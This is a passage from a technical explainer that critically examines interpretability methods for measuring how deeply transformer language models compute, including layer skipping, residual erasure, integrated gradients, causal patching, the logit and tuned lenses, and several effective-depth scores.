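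Csordás and colleagues conclude that in their second half the models "do not build further on intermediate representations computed in earlier layers". The skipping results support a narrower claim, that late layers compose little *with each other*. If "earlier layers" includes the first half, skipping late layers can't establish the broader conclusion. A late layer could combine two features from the first half into a new one that affects the current prediction but that no other layer uses. Skipping it would have no effect on later layers, just as skipping layer 2 has none in the four-feature example, even though layer 2 is the one that composes.

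### Removing an update from one layer's input

The heatmaps so far include indirect effects, so they don't show which layers read directly from which. To find the direct links, Csordás and colleagues use a local variant. They take the residual stream from the normal run, subtract layer s's update from the input of one later layer l, and measure how much l's update changes. The subtraction doesn't carry forward to other layers, so only l's update changes.

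Suppose layer 3 in the four-feature example copied slot 3 instead of slot 1. Skipping layer 1 would leave slot 3 empty, so layer 3 would write nothing and the ordinary layer effect E(1, 3) would be 1. In the local variant, we subtract only layer 1's update from layer 3's normal input, which turns (1, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 1, 0). Slot 3 still holds 1, so layer 3 writes the same update as before and the local effect is 0. This correctly shows that layer 3 reads from layer 2 and not from layer 1. However, the model could never produce the input used in this test, because slot 3 holds a product while slot 2, one of its factors, is empty.

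The formula for this variant in an early preprint doesn't match the description. It sets h̄_l := h_l − h_s. But h_s is the entire stream that enters layer s, including the embedding and every update before it. To remove only layer s's contribution, as the text describes, the formula would have to be

```
h̄_l := h_l − (h_{s+1} − h_s)
```

The difference between the printed formula and the description in the text is large. For the layer right after s, the printed formula would leave only layer s's own update in the input. Nearly every pair of nearby layers should then show a strong effect, particularly late in the network, where the stream has accumulated the most. But Csordás and colleagues describe the bright spots in the future-token map as sparse, which fits the description in the text much better. Their public code should show which version they ran, and is worth checking before repeating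 the experiment.

They interpret a bright spot as a layer that builds on another layer's features. In the future-token version, they suggest that the bright spots come from mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. An induction head would look like this, because removing the early layer's update at the first "Anna Kowalska" would change the later layer's update at the second "Anna". The layers in such pairs aren't always close together, which also fits this interpretation.

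However, a bright spot doesn't identify the mechanism. A layer contains many attention heads and an MLP, and the map doesn't show which of them responded or what they read. Confirming an induction head would require finding the head, checking that it attends to the token after the earlier "Anna", and showing that it stops doing so when the early feature is missing.

The local map of Qwen 3 32B is unusual in that a single layer carries most of the information from previous layers to future tokens at once. This layer depends directly on many earlier ones, so it composes their features in the formal sense. This is also consistent with the ordinary skipping test, in which the model started integrating information across tokens late.

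### What a large or small effect can mean

Taking the maximum makes a weak result more informative than a strong one. Suppose skipping a layer changes a later layer's update by 90 per cent at one token in a thousand and by 2 per cent everywhere else. The maximum is then 0.9, while the mean is about 0.02. A bright cell therefore shows only that the later layer depended on the earlier one for at least one token, whereas a dark cell shows that the later layer's update barely changed even at the most affected token. The weak effects in Llama's second half are dark cells, so taking the mean could only have made them weaker.

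These results still come from only ten prompts. If a mechanism appears in one problem out of 50, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of ten random problems will contain it. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics because earlier work found it to be the most sensitive to changes in the layers, so it is a sensible place to look for deep computation. But the problems are short and of one type, so they would be unlikely to reveal the effect of a layer that links distant passages in a long document.

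The maps also limit the range to between 0 and 1, so an update that vanishes gets the same colour as one that reverses. This limit also hides a problem with dividing by the length of the layer's normal update. Where a layer normally writes almost nothing, a tiny absolute change can be several times as long as that update, and taking the maximum over tokens will select such a token.

The false dependence that normalisation can create between layers isn't always slight. Suppose the layers in the four-feature example read the stream only after rescaling it to length 1. Layer 1 still writes 1, which makes the stream √2 long. Layer 2 now reads 0.71 in both of the slots it uses and writes 0.5, and the stream grows to a length of 1.5. Layer 3 reads 1/1.5 and writes 0.67. If we skip layer 1, the stream keeps its length of 1, and layer 3 writes 1 instead. The effect is

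```
E(1, 3) = |0.67 − 1| / 0.67 = 0.5
```

Layer 3 copies slot 1, which layer 1 never touches, yet skipping layer 1 has an effect on layer 3 equal to half the plot's maximum value. Skipping layer 2 has a much smaller effect on layer 3, about 0.06.

This false dependence grows with the size of the missing update. Removing an update at right angles to the stream scales up the rest of the next layer's normalised input by a factor of √(1 + r²), where r is the update's size relative to the stream. The increase is 12 per cent for r = 0.5 but only half a per cent for r = 0.1. Llama's first half makes the larger updates, so normalisation exaggerates the difference between the halves.

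If a layer's update is only a tenth as long as the residual stream (r = 0.1), removing it changes the next layer's input by about a tenth, and most layers will respond weakly to that whether or not they use the feature. Suppose later layers respond in proportion to the relative change in their input. Skipping an early layer with r = 0.5 would then have five times the effect of skipping a late one with r = 0.1, even if later layers use both updates in the same way. Dividing each effect by r would give a fairer comparison of how sensitive later layers are to each update relative to its size.

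Two results suggest that update size doesn't fully explain the weak effects of late layers. Late updates hardly change other layers but strongly change the current prediction, so they aren't too small to matter. In Qwen 3 32B, the relative size of the updates doesn't drop in the second half of the model, but the late layers still have reduced effects on future predictions. Neither result shows how much of the contrast in Llama would remain after correcting for size.

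Skipping also tests only one layer at a time. If 20 late layers each write 5 per cent of a feature that a later layer needs, removing any one of them leaves 95 per cent of the feature in place. All 20 cells would be dark, indicating little effect, even though the later layer depends on the group.

A large effect between two layers doesn't always mean that the second composes new features from the first's output. In the propose-and-reject pattern, the second layer removes some of what the first wrote, so the layer effect is high because the second has less to remove when the first is skipped. Other layers may also change their output in ways that compensate for the missing layer, and these changes count as effects too.

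### Depth score, causal score and permutation score

A heatmap with thousands of cells is hard to compare across models or tasks, so researchers reduce it to a single number. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues is the average layer index, weighted by each layer's effect:

```
d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l
```

The score e_l is layer l's maximum effect on future tokens in each later layer, averaged over those later layers. The split between past and future tokens is made at several positions in the answer. The scores show where the influential layers are, and they are used to test whether harder problems move the computation to later layers.

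In an 80-layer model whose layers all have the same effect, d is 40.5. If only the first 40 layers have an effect, d is 20.5. If the last 40 have half the effect of the first 40, d is 33.8. Multiplying all effects by ten leaves d unchanged, so d doesn't measure how strongly the layers depend on each other. Very different patterns can also give the same d. If only the two middle layers have an effect, d is 40.5, the same as when all layers have equal effects.

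The weights measure effects on later layers, so the score gives the position of the layers that supply features rather than the layers that combine them. In the original four-feature example, e_1 is 0.5 (the mean of 1 and 0), e_2 is 0, and layer 3 has no later layer to affect. The depth score is therefore 1, although layer 2 combines the features.

The causal score of Muhtar and colleagues measures the overall strength of the effects instead of their position. It averages E(s, l) over all later layers l, then over all N layers s, and divides by √N:

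```
S_causal = (1/√N) · (1/N) · Σ_s [ mean of E(s, l) over all l > s ]
```

No layers follow the last one, so its term must count as zero. A high score means that removing a layer typically disrupts later layers.

Dividing by √N makes it harder to compare models of different depth. Suppose that skipping a layer changes later updates by 50 per cent on average in both a 12-layer and a 32-layer model. The division alone would make the causal score nearly 40 per cent lower in the deeper model, at about 0.09 instead of 0.14. Muhtar and colleagues report that the causal score fell as they increased depth from 12 to 32 layers, and take this as a sign that layers in deeper models are less effective. The fall supports this only to the extent that it is larger than the drop caused by the division.

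Their permutation score doesn't remove any layer. It exchanges two layers, leaves the rest in place, and measures how much the model's loss changes relative to its normal value:

```
P(i, j) = |loss after swapping i and j − normal loss| / |normal loss|
```

The model's score is the average over all pairs. Muhtar and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the layers have specialised roles, and a score near zero as a sign of redundancy. Swapping two neighbouring layers also tests whether they depend on each other. If neither layer's update changes when the other's update is added to its input, both orders give the same sum.

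Swapping two non-adjacent layers also changes their order relative to the layers between them. In the four-feature example without normalisation, swapping layers 2 and 3 changes nothing, but swapping layers 1 and 2 leaves slot 3 empty, because layer 2 then multiplies before slot 2 is filled. Swapping layers 1 and 3 also leaves slot 3 empty, even though neither uses the other's output, because layer 1 then runs after layer 2, which needs layer 1's output.

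## Erasing a token's state to see how long it is needed

Residual erasure, which Csordás and colleagues used alongside layer skipping, removes everything the model has accumulated at one token's position up to a chosen depth, whereas skipping removes only a single layer's update.

### Replacing one vector with an average

Residual erasure needs a replacement vector that carries no information about the prompt. Csordás and colleagues use the average residual vector at a given layer, taken over many GSM8K examples and all token positions in them. For a chosen position t and layer l, they change the stream that leaves layer l at that position only:

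```
h̄_{l+1}[t]  = average residual vector
h̄_{l+1}[t'] = h_{l+1}[t']     for every other position t'
```

The layers above l then run as usual. The effect of the erasure is the largest distance ||y − ȳ|| between the normal and altered probabilities at any token of the answer. A full map needs one run for each pair of position and layer, or 1,280 runs for a 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model.

In the printed formula, the average has index l and the vector it replaces has index l + 1, so the average may come from one layer too low. Vectors at neighbouring depths are usually similar enough that this makes little difference.

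Suppose a six-layer model reads "3 + 4 + 5 =". In layer 2, attention copies the three numbers to the position of the equals sign. At that position, layer 3 adds 3 and 4, layer 4 adds 5 to the result, and layers 5 and 6 raise the probability of "12". If we erase the vector at "3" after layer 1, the answer changes because layer 2 can no longer copy the 3. If we erase it after layer 2, the answer stays the same because the 3 has already been copied. On a map of position against depth, where bright cells mark erasures that change the answer, the row for "3" is bright up to layer 1 and dark from layer 2 on. The last bright cell in a row shows the greatest depth at which later layers still need that token's vector.

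Erasing "3" after layer 2 removes its embedding and everything that layers 1 and 2 wrote at its position. All other positions stay the same, including the copy at the equals sign. Skipping layer 2 would instead remove that layer's update at every position, so none of the three numbers would reach the equals sign. Feature erasure is something that layers do themselves, not an intervention.

If the model stores the same information at two positions and reads from both, erasing either one may change very little. A cell can therefore be dark even when later layers use the vector.

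The average may also be less neutral than intended if it includes first positions. Llama 3.1 8B has a very long vector at the first position, which can make the average point mostly in that vector's direction. Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, so later layers might treat the erased token as a second sink. Leaving first positions out of the average avoids this.

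### Integrated gradients

Beside erasure, Csordás and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It compares the model's output for an input x with its output for a neutral baseline x', and divides the difference among the entries of x. The share of entry i is

```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i  dα
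```

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of the right answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral averages the slope of F with respect to entry i along this line, and the factor in front is how far entry i moves. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

The slope at x alone fails to measure x's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The inputs' shares always add up to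 F(x) − F(x'), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In a transformer, the entries can come from a token's residual vector at some layer, and the scores then form a map of the same shape as the erasure map. Csordás and colleagues compute the gradients only for the answer tokens. Hu and colleagues do the same with the answer tokens' logits, the values that the model converts into probabilities.

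The two maps can disagree even when neither contains an error. Suppose the output is min(x_1, x_2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path between them, x_1 is the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x_1 and none to x_2. But erasing x_2, by setting it to 0, lowers the output from 1 to 0. A composed result often needs two features at once, and integrated gradients can assign zero to one of them.

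The baseline also affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding vector for text models, but zero is an awkward choice partway through a pre-normalisation model because normalisation removes differences in vector length. Much of the change in output may therefore happen very close to zero, where a sum over a few dozen points can miss it.

The software tool *IG-Lens* applies integrated gradients to a model's layers. It splits the final probability of a token into one contribution per layer, and the contributions add up exactly to the change from the baseline. This is useful for tracking how much each layer contributes, but a single number per layer can't show which layers depend on each other.

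### One sum and one two-hop question

Csordás and colleagues reason that if a model composes step by step, tokens that enter the calculation later should stay important into deeper layers. In "3 + 4 + 5 =", the row for "5" would stay bright through more layers than the rows for "3" and "4".

They didn't find this in Llama 3.1 8B. On a basic arithmetic prompt, both measures show all tokens as equally important until about the middle of the network, and the second half has minimal effect. Tokens from later steps don't stay important longer than the others. On a two-hop question, the results are less clear, but the second half again shows no sign of computation useful for the prediction. The answer to that question is four tokens long, which gives a stronger gradient signal than a single token.

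These maps come from two prompts, one for arithmetic and one for two-hop reasoning, even fewer than the ten used for the layer-skipping results.

The added evidence for this pattern comes more from new models than from new prompts. Csordás and colleagues obtained the same result in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen 3, the tokens matter for more of the layers than in Llama, but later steps still don't reach deeper than earlier ones. Hu and colleagues found a marked decline in the second half of Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B parameters, at a similar relative depth in each. The method can detect differences in depth between steps, since Csordás and colleagues did see later steps reach deeper in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, especially in MoEUT, a design with shared layers.

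### Patching in the state from a matched prompt

Causal patching replaces a token's vector with the vector from another prompt that differs in one respect, rather than with an average. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* applies it to short family stories that end just before a relation word, so the answer is a single token.

A story might state that Adam is Ben's brother, Ben is Carl's brother and Carl is Dan's brother, which makes Adam Dan's brother. Changing the middle relation to "father" makes Adam Dan's uncle. The experiment runs both stories and stores all their residual vectors. It then runs the "father" story again, replaces the vector at one position and one layer with the corresponding vector from the "brother" story, and lets the remaining layers run. The recovery score measures how far this brings back the original prediction:

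```
d        = logit of "brother" − logit of "uncle"
recovery = max(0, (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed))
```

If d is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A patch that pushes the model further towards "uncle" scores 0, because the formula sets negative values to 0.

Patching the embedding at the changed word restores the original prediction completely, because it puts the old word back. In later layers, recovery at that position stays high as long as the information hasn't left it or the final token still gets the information from there. Recovery falls once other positions hold the information from "father", which a patch at the changed word can no longer remove. At the final token, recovery rises as the information arrives and has to reach 1 by the last layer. If a patch at a position in between restores the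 prediction, the model routes information through that position. Averages over several stories therefore show one falling curve and one rising curve. In the layers where both are low, the information is spread over several tokens.

The score is meaningful only if changing the word also changes the model's prediction, since otherwise there is nothing to recover. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* therefore keeps only stories in which the top prediction changes, whether or not either prediction is correct. It uses 30 stories for each combination of model and chain length, or fewer where not enough predictions changed. The later comparison of short and long chains relies on this sample being much larger than two prompts.

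The direction of the patch can matter too. In models trained further on the family task, patching "brother" vectors into an "uncle" story worked much less well than the reverse. These models generally attend less to sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged, than to relations such as "uncle". Information about "uncle" has therefore already spread to later tokens, and replacing one vector can't remove it from them. So a low recovery score in one direction is weak evidence that the vector is unimportant.

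### What each replacement removes

The average in residual erasure and the matched vector in causal patching remove very different amounts of information. A more specific average, which *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls context-aware mean ablation, removes an amount in between. For the "4" in "3 + 4 + 5 =", it averages over prompts of the same form that have a 4 in the same place but other numbers elsewhere. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also lists a random vector of the same length as the original, which it inserts over a band of several layers.

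| Replacement vector | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many texts and positions | The token, its place and its context | What most vectors have in common |
| Average over prompts of the same form, with the same token in the same place | What the token has gathered from the parts that vary | The token, its place and the form of the prompt |
| Vector from a matched prompt | What depends on the changed word | Everything the two prompts share |
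| Random direction | Everything except the length | The length |

A bright cell in an erasure map can therefore mean that later layers depend on the value of a number, or only on the presence of a number at that position. The cell may also be bright because erasure gives later layers a vector they would never normally receive, which disrupts their computation. Patching largely avoids these ambiguities but can miss real dependence. If later layers use only the fact that a relative is male, swapping "brother" for "father" doesn't affect them, and the position looks unimportant.

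Mamidanna and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They replaced the vectors at all positions with context-aware averages for the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B and restricted which tokens could exchange information afterwards. On sums of three numbers, the altered model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the full model solved. It solved none of them when the replacements were averages over random tokens, embeddings copied straight to that depth, or vectors produced by running each token through those layers on its own. So a model can still add correctly without nearly all the information its tokens exchange in the first 15 layers, as long as each vector keeps its number and the general form of the task.

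### Composition at the answer position

In the six-layer example, layer 4 needs the result of layer 3, yet the rows for "3", "4" and "5" all go dark at layer 2. Both additions happen at the equals sign after the numbers have arrived there, so they can't show up in the numbers' rows. A model that composes would therefore produce the same kind of map as the arithmetic map that Csordás and colleagues interpret as a sign that no composition is happening.

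The row of the equals sign can't show whether later layers compose features either. The model applies its output matrix to the final vector at that position, so replacing the vector there with an average changes the prediction at any depth, whether or not the layers above compose features. This also affects how to interpret a version of Llama 3.2 3B that Csordás and colleagues trained further on arithmetic. Skipping layers seemed to show that it computed more deeply than before, but the erasure maps showed late effects only at the last one or two tokens before the answer, and they called the change superficial. It may well be, but late composition would also happen at those positions if the model had already gathered the numbers there.

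Several experiments show that information moves in this way. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) removes only the distinction between singular and plural from individual tokens in BERT. Removing it from the noun that sets the number hurt performance only up to layer 8, while removing it from the target position, where the model has to use it, hurt only after layer 9. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a similar shift in a LLaMA3-8B model after edits to its stored facts. Replacing the vector at the last token of the subject mattered mainly in earlier layers, while replacing the one at the end of the prompt mattered mainly in later layers.

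For arithmetic, Mamidanna and colleagues identified the layers that move information to the last token. After the 15 layers of averaging, they let only the last token attend to the others, and only for a limited number of layers. Two layers were enough, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). In later layers, every token could attend only to itself and the first token, so the rest of the calculation had to happen at the last position. They also cut the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, without averaging, one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 caused a large drop in accuracy on every arithmetic task, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two.

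Only a few attention heads carry the numbers between tokens. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers of the restricted model, and it still got 95.5 per cent of the sums right. Of the important heads, one in layer 16 attends to the first number, and two in layer 15 attend to the second and third.

These results explain why an erasure map of arithmetic in a 32-layer Llama should go dark near the middle in all rows at once. They also place the calculation in the second half of the network. The first number reaches the last position only in layer 16, so in the restricted model no earlier layer can combine all three. With the logit lens, the right answer is among the top three candidates only from about layer 24. This doesn't show that the calculation takes eight layers, because the sum might exist earlier in a form that the output matrix can't decode. But some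 layer in the second half has to compose a new feature, the sum, from the numbers that layers 15 and 16 delivered.

Mamidanna and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion about composition, which their evidence supports well. They argue that the model doesn't compute 3 + 4 in early layers, store the 7 at the position of the "4" and add the 5 later. The restricted model can't do this, yet it answers almost as well as the full one. These sums therefore don't require composition *across* positions, though the model may still work through a chain of steps at the last position. The restricted model matches the full one about as closely in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the erasure maps. But on word problems and Python code, it solves at most 2 per cent of what the full model solves, so the result doesn't carry over to GSM8K.

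A long bright row is not reliable evidence of deep composition either. If layer 5 of the six-layer model copied the three numbers and layer 6 added them all at once, their rows would stay bright up to layer 4, even though the model would take fewer steps than before. The longer rows in Qwen 3 could reflect this kind of late copying.

Layer skipping gives better evidence about the answer position, because the version that measures all tokens includes it. In that version too, the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had only weak effects on each other, which is evidence against a long chain of steps, subject to the earlier caveat about small updates. A more direct test for the sum would change only the intermediate result. If the model represents 3 + 4 as a 7 at the equals sign, replacing the 7 with an 8 should change the answer from 12 to 13. Swapping the whole vector can't test this,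 because it locates an important state without identifying which feature in it matters, as *Copying Before Suppression* points out.

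## Early predictions and single-number effective depth

Unlike skipping, erasure and patching, which change a run and measure the consequences, the logit lens doesn't alter the run. It converts the residual stream partway up the model into a prediction as though no layers were left, which shows how close the stream already is to the final output. Researchers have also reduced curves from the lens and from other measurements to a single number called effective depth.

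### Reading the stream with the output matrix

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. For the stream h_l it is

```
LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) · W_out
```

where W_out is the model's own output matrix, and the resulting scores become probabilities in the usual way. The final stream is h_l plus the updates of every layer from l onwards, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if all those layers added nothing. It amounts to skipping the whole rest of the model at once.

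In a 48-layer GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes give nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the final prediction is usually among the leading candidates, and the later layers mostly reorder them. After the words "model with 175", for example, the lens shows "million" partway up, and the model ends on a comma. (The correct continuation was "billion".)

Intermediate vectors need not be readable in this way. A model could rotate the stream at every layer and have each later layer compensate. It would compute the same function, but the lens would produce nonsense until nearly the last layer. The post suggests that residual connections make this unlikely, because a layer that adds a small update leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

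The lens does miss some information. One test text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks high only in the last few layers. The model must have stored the word in some form at its earlier position to copy it later. When the lens doesn't show an answer, the model may not have retrieved it yet, or may hold it in a form the output matrix can't decode.

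### Two measures of distance from the final output

KL divergence compares the whole distribution at layer l with the final one. If p(v) is the final probability of token v and q_l(v) its probability under the lens, then

```
KL_l = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q_l(v) )
```

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model's final output gives "Kowalska" a probability of 70 per cent, and we group all other tokens into one alternative. If the lens gives "Kowalska" 10 per cent at some layer, the divergence is 0.7 ln 7 + 0.3 ln(1/3), or about 1.03. If it gives 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.02. Most of the fall in KL divergence therefore comes from getting the distribution roughly right, and very little comes from the last adjustments.

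Top-5 overlap is the share of the five most likely tokens in the model's final output that are also in the lens's top five. It ignores order and probability, so it can be 1 even if the lens ranks the final answer fifth, with a probability of 2 per cent.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the KL divergence starts to drop and the overlap starts to rise sharply near the middle of the network. This is about where the cosine changes sign, the updates shrink and the effects on future tokens fade. They take this as further evidence that the second half only refines the prediction. They call this surprising and apparently wasteful, since only the top few tokens matter in practice.

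But the two curves don't favour refinement over its main rival, that the second half computes the answer. In that case too, the answer would become readable only in the second half, as seems to happen in the three-number sums that Mamidanna and colleagues studied. The evidence for refinement has to come from the weak effects that late layers have on one another. The lens also shows that the readable prediction changes a great deal while those layers run.

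### Training a lens for each layer

A late drop in KL divergence could also come from the lens itself, if the residual stream only gradually takes on a form that the output matrix can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) documents several such failures. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

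The logit lens is also biased, meaning that its average prediction over many texts differs from the model's average final prediction. The KL divergence between these two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison, was 0.0068 bits.

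Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The layers above l may add roughly the same vector to the stream whatever the text is. The logit lens leaves this constant out, so the output matrix receives a vector unlike any it normally gets. The directions that represent features also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

```
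TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)
```

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for predicting the next token more accurately than the model does.

The resulting predictions had much less bias and were closer to the text that followed. A lens trained for one layer also worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, which is consistent with a gradual drift across layers. To check that the lens relies on features the model also uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's residual stream. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's final prediction.

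The tuned lens gives the best prediction of the final output that a linear correction and the output matrix can extract from h_l. Layers l and above may compute that output differently, so the lens's prediction doesn't establish that the model has already made the same prediction at layer l.

### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to study in more detail how predictions form. They applied it to GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In their "guess-then-refine" account, early layers predict frequent tokens as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

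In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent.

The idea that early layers *propose* frequent tokens is harder to support. With the logit lens, the top tokens in early layers are mostly rare. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode those layers. But the tuned lens could produce frequent tokens by itself. If h_l held no usable information about the next token, the lens would minimise its training loss by always outputting the model's average final distribution, whose top token is a very frequent one. Gupta and colleagues argue that pretraining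 leads the model to guess frequent tokens in early layers, but the pretraining loss depends only on the final output. The lens's training objective is the one that rewards a sensible guess at layer 1.

They tested for this bias in two ways. The average probability that the tuned lens gives to frequent tokens in early layers matches their average probability in the final output, but training pushes the lens towards this result. In a second, stronger test, they trained a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on the loss, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. But they reduced the influence of only this one token. If the output matrix represents frequent words in similar directions, a lens matrix that learns to make "a" and "of" more likely may also make "the" more likely.

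The refinement part of the account is better supported, because the early residual stream doesn't yet contain the final prediction in a form that either lens can decode. This is true whether the early predictions come from the model or from the lens.

A patching experiment on Pythia 6.9B provides evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues ran the model on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and stored the vector at the answer position. They then inserted this vector at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", though neither was an option. The vector at that depth therefore already determined what kind of answer the model would give.

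The switch should come at the layer where all valid options first fill the tuned lens's top ranks. This predicted the switch well in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked high among the sentiment answers even though it wasn't an option. Gupta and colleagues describe the two phases as collecting the options and then reasoning between them. The patching results support the first phase. The evidence for the second is that the lens's top-ranked option keeps changing in later layers, which could be reasoning or a slow accumulation of evidence.

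### When the answer is readable but the work isn't finished

In the sentiment task, the tuned lens on average ranks "positive" first in Pythia 6.9B until the last layer. The right answer for a favourable review is therefore readable long before the end, but the lens would show the same answer for an unfavourable review. Later layers still have to compute whether this default is correct. An early exit at the first layer with the right answer would look accurate on favourable reviews only because the default matches them.

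Frequent words raise the same problem. Gupta and colleagues report that words such as "the" reach first rank at around layer 5 when they are the final prediction, while nouns and verbs reach it closer to layer 20. If the lens ranks "the" first at layer 5 for most texts, this default will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the". They got similar results using the last layer at which a token enters the top ranks, but a default that turns out to be right can also enter those ranks early and stay there.

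Composition can also continue after the model has reached a well-founded answer. Suppose "Kowalska" has 60 per cent probability at layer 20 because an induction head copied it. Layer 25 could then combine two features, "this passage is a list of employees" and "only one employee is called Anna", into a new feature that makes "Kowalska" more likely. The layer has composed a new feature, but the top token doesn't change and the KL divergence falls by about 0.02.

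Besides the next-token prediction, the residual stream can carry features that only later positions use. The logit lens misses these unless they happen to raise the probability of some token. *interpreting GPT* notes that the lens extracts only part of the information in the activations. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* pairs the lens with causal patching to follow both the changing prediction and the movement of information between tokens.

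### Three effective depths for one model

Despite these limits, a curve that falls or rises with depth makes it tempting to pick out one layer as the point where the important work ends. Hu and colleagues do this in three ways and call each result the effective depth:

- the layer where the residual cosine similarity, averaged over attention, the MLP and the whole layer, goes from negative to positive;
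- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence drops below half its highest value;
- the layer where the top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3.

For Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, they get three different answers on GSM8K. They report the ratio as (layer + 1)/64, which suggests that they number layers from 0.

| Definition | Layer | Ratio | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 46 | 0.73 | 17 |
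| KL below half its maximum | 57 | 0.91 | 6 |
| Top-5 overlap above 0.3 | 59 | 0.94 | 4 |

If the layers after the effective depth only refine the prediction, this model has 17 such layers under the cosine definition and 4 under the other two. Hu and colleagues conclude that models fail to exploit their available depth. The cosine result gives this conclusion some support, but under the other two definitions the model uses more than 90 per cent of its layers.

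Between layers 46 and 57, the layers write mostly along directions already in the stream, which the cosine definition counts as refinement. Yet the logit lens's prediction is still more than half its maximum distance from the final one. Either these layers do more than make small adjustments to a prediction, or the logit lens can't decode the prediction they are adjusting.

The threshold for overlap is also low. An average of 0.3 means that the two lists share, on average, 1.5 tokens out of five. When Qwen2.5-32B reaches its "effective depth" at layer 59, about two thirds of the final top five are still missing from the lens's list. A higher threshold would move the effective depth even closer to the last layer.

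In an appendix, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable, particularly the two based on the logit lens. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model trained to write out long chains of thought. Its KL-based effective depth is layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME24, but layer 1 on GSM8K, where the cosine definition gives layer 16 and the overlap definition gives layer 23.

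They don't explain the value of 1, but the definition can easily produce such results. Suppose the KL divergence is 20 at layer 0, drops to 9 at layer 1 and stays there until layer 22. Half the maximum is 10, so the effective depth is 1, although the prediction doesn't improve over the next 21 layers. If the first value had been 17, the effective depth would have been after layer 22. The result depends on the layer with the highest KL divergence, which is often where the logit lens is least reliable.

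The layer given by the cosine definition can also jump between tasks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also has 28 layers, it is layer 16 on HellaSwag and AIME24 but layer 11 on GSM8K. When the cosine curve stays close to zero over several layers, small differences between texts can change where it crosses zero. Variation of this size makes it hard to interpret differences of a few layers between tasks or between training methods, which Hu and colleagues also compare.

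### Similarity between every pair of layers

Gahtan and colleagues use the name effective depth (D_eff) for a number that summarizes the similarities between all pairs of layers, without using predictions or thresholds. D_eff is about 1.34 for Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, the same number as Qwen2.5-32B.

The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Gahtan and colleagues run 10,000 passages of web text through a model and average the stream over the tokens of each passage. This gives one vector per passage at each depth. They stack the vectors after layer l into a matrix H_l, with one row per passage, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

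```
CKA(H_l, H_m) = ||H_mᵀ H_l||² / ( ||H_lᵀ H_l|| · ||H_mᵀ H_m|| )
```

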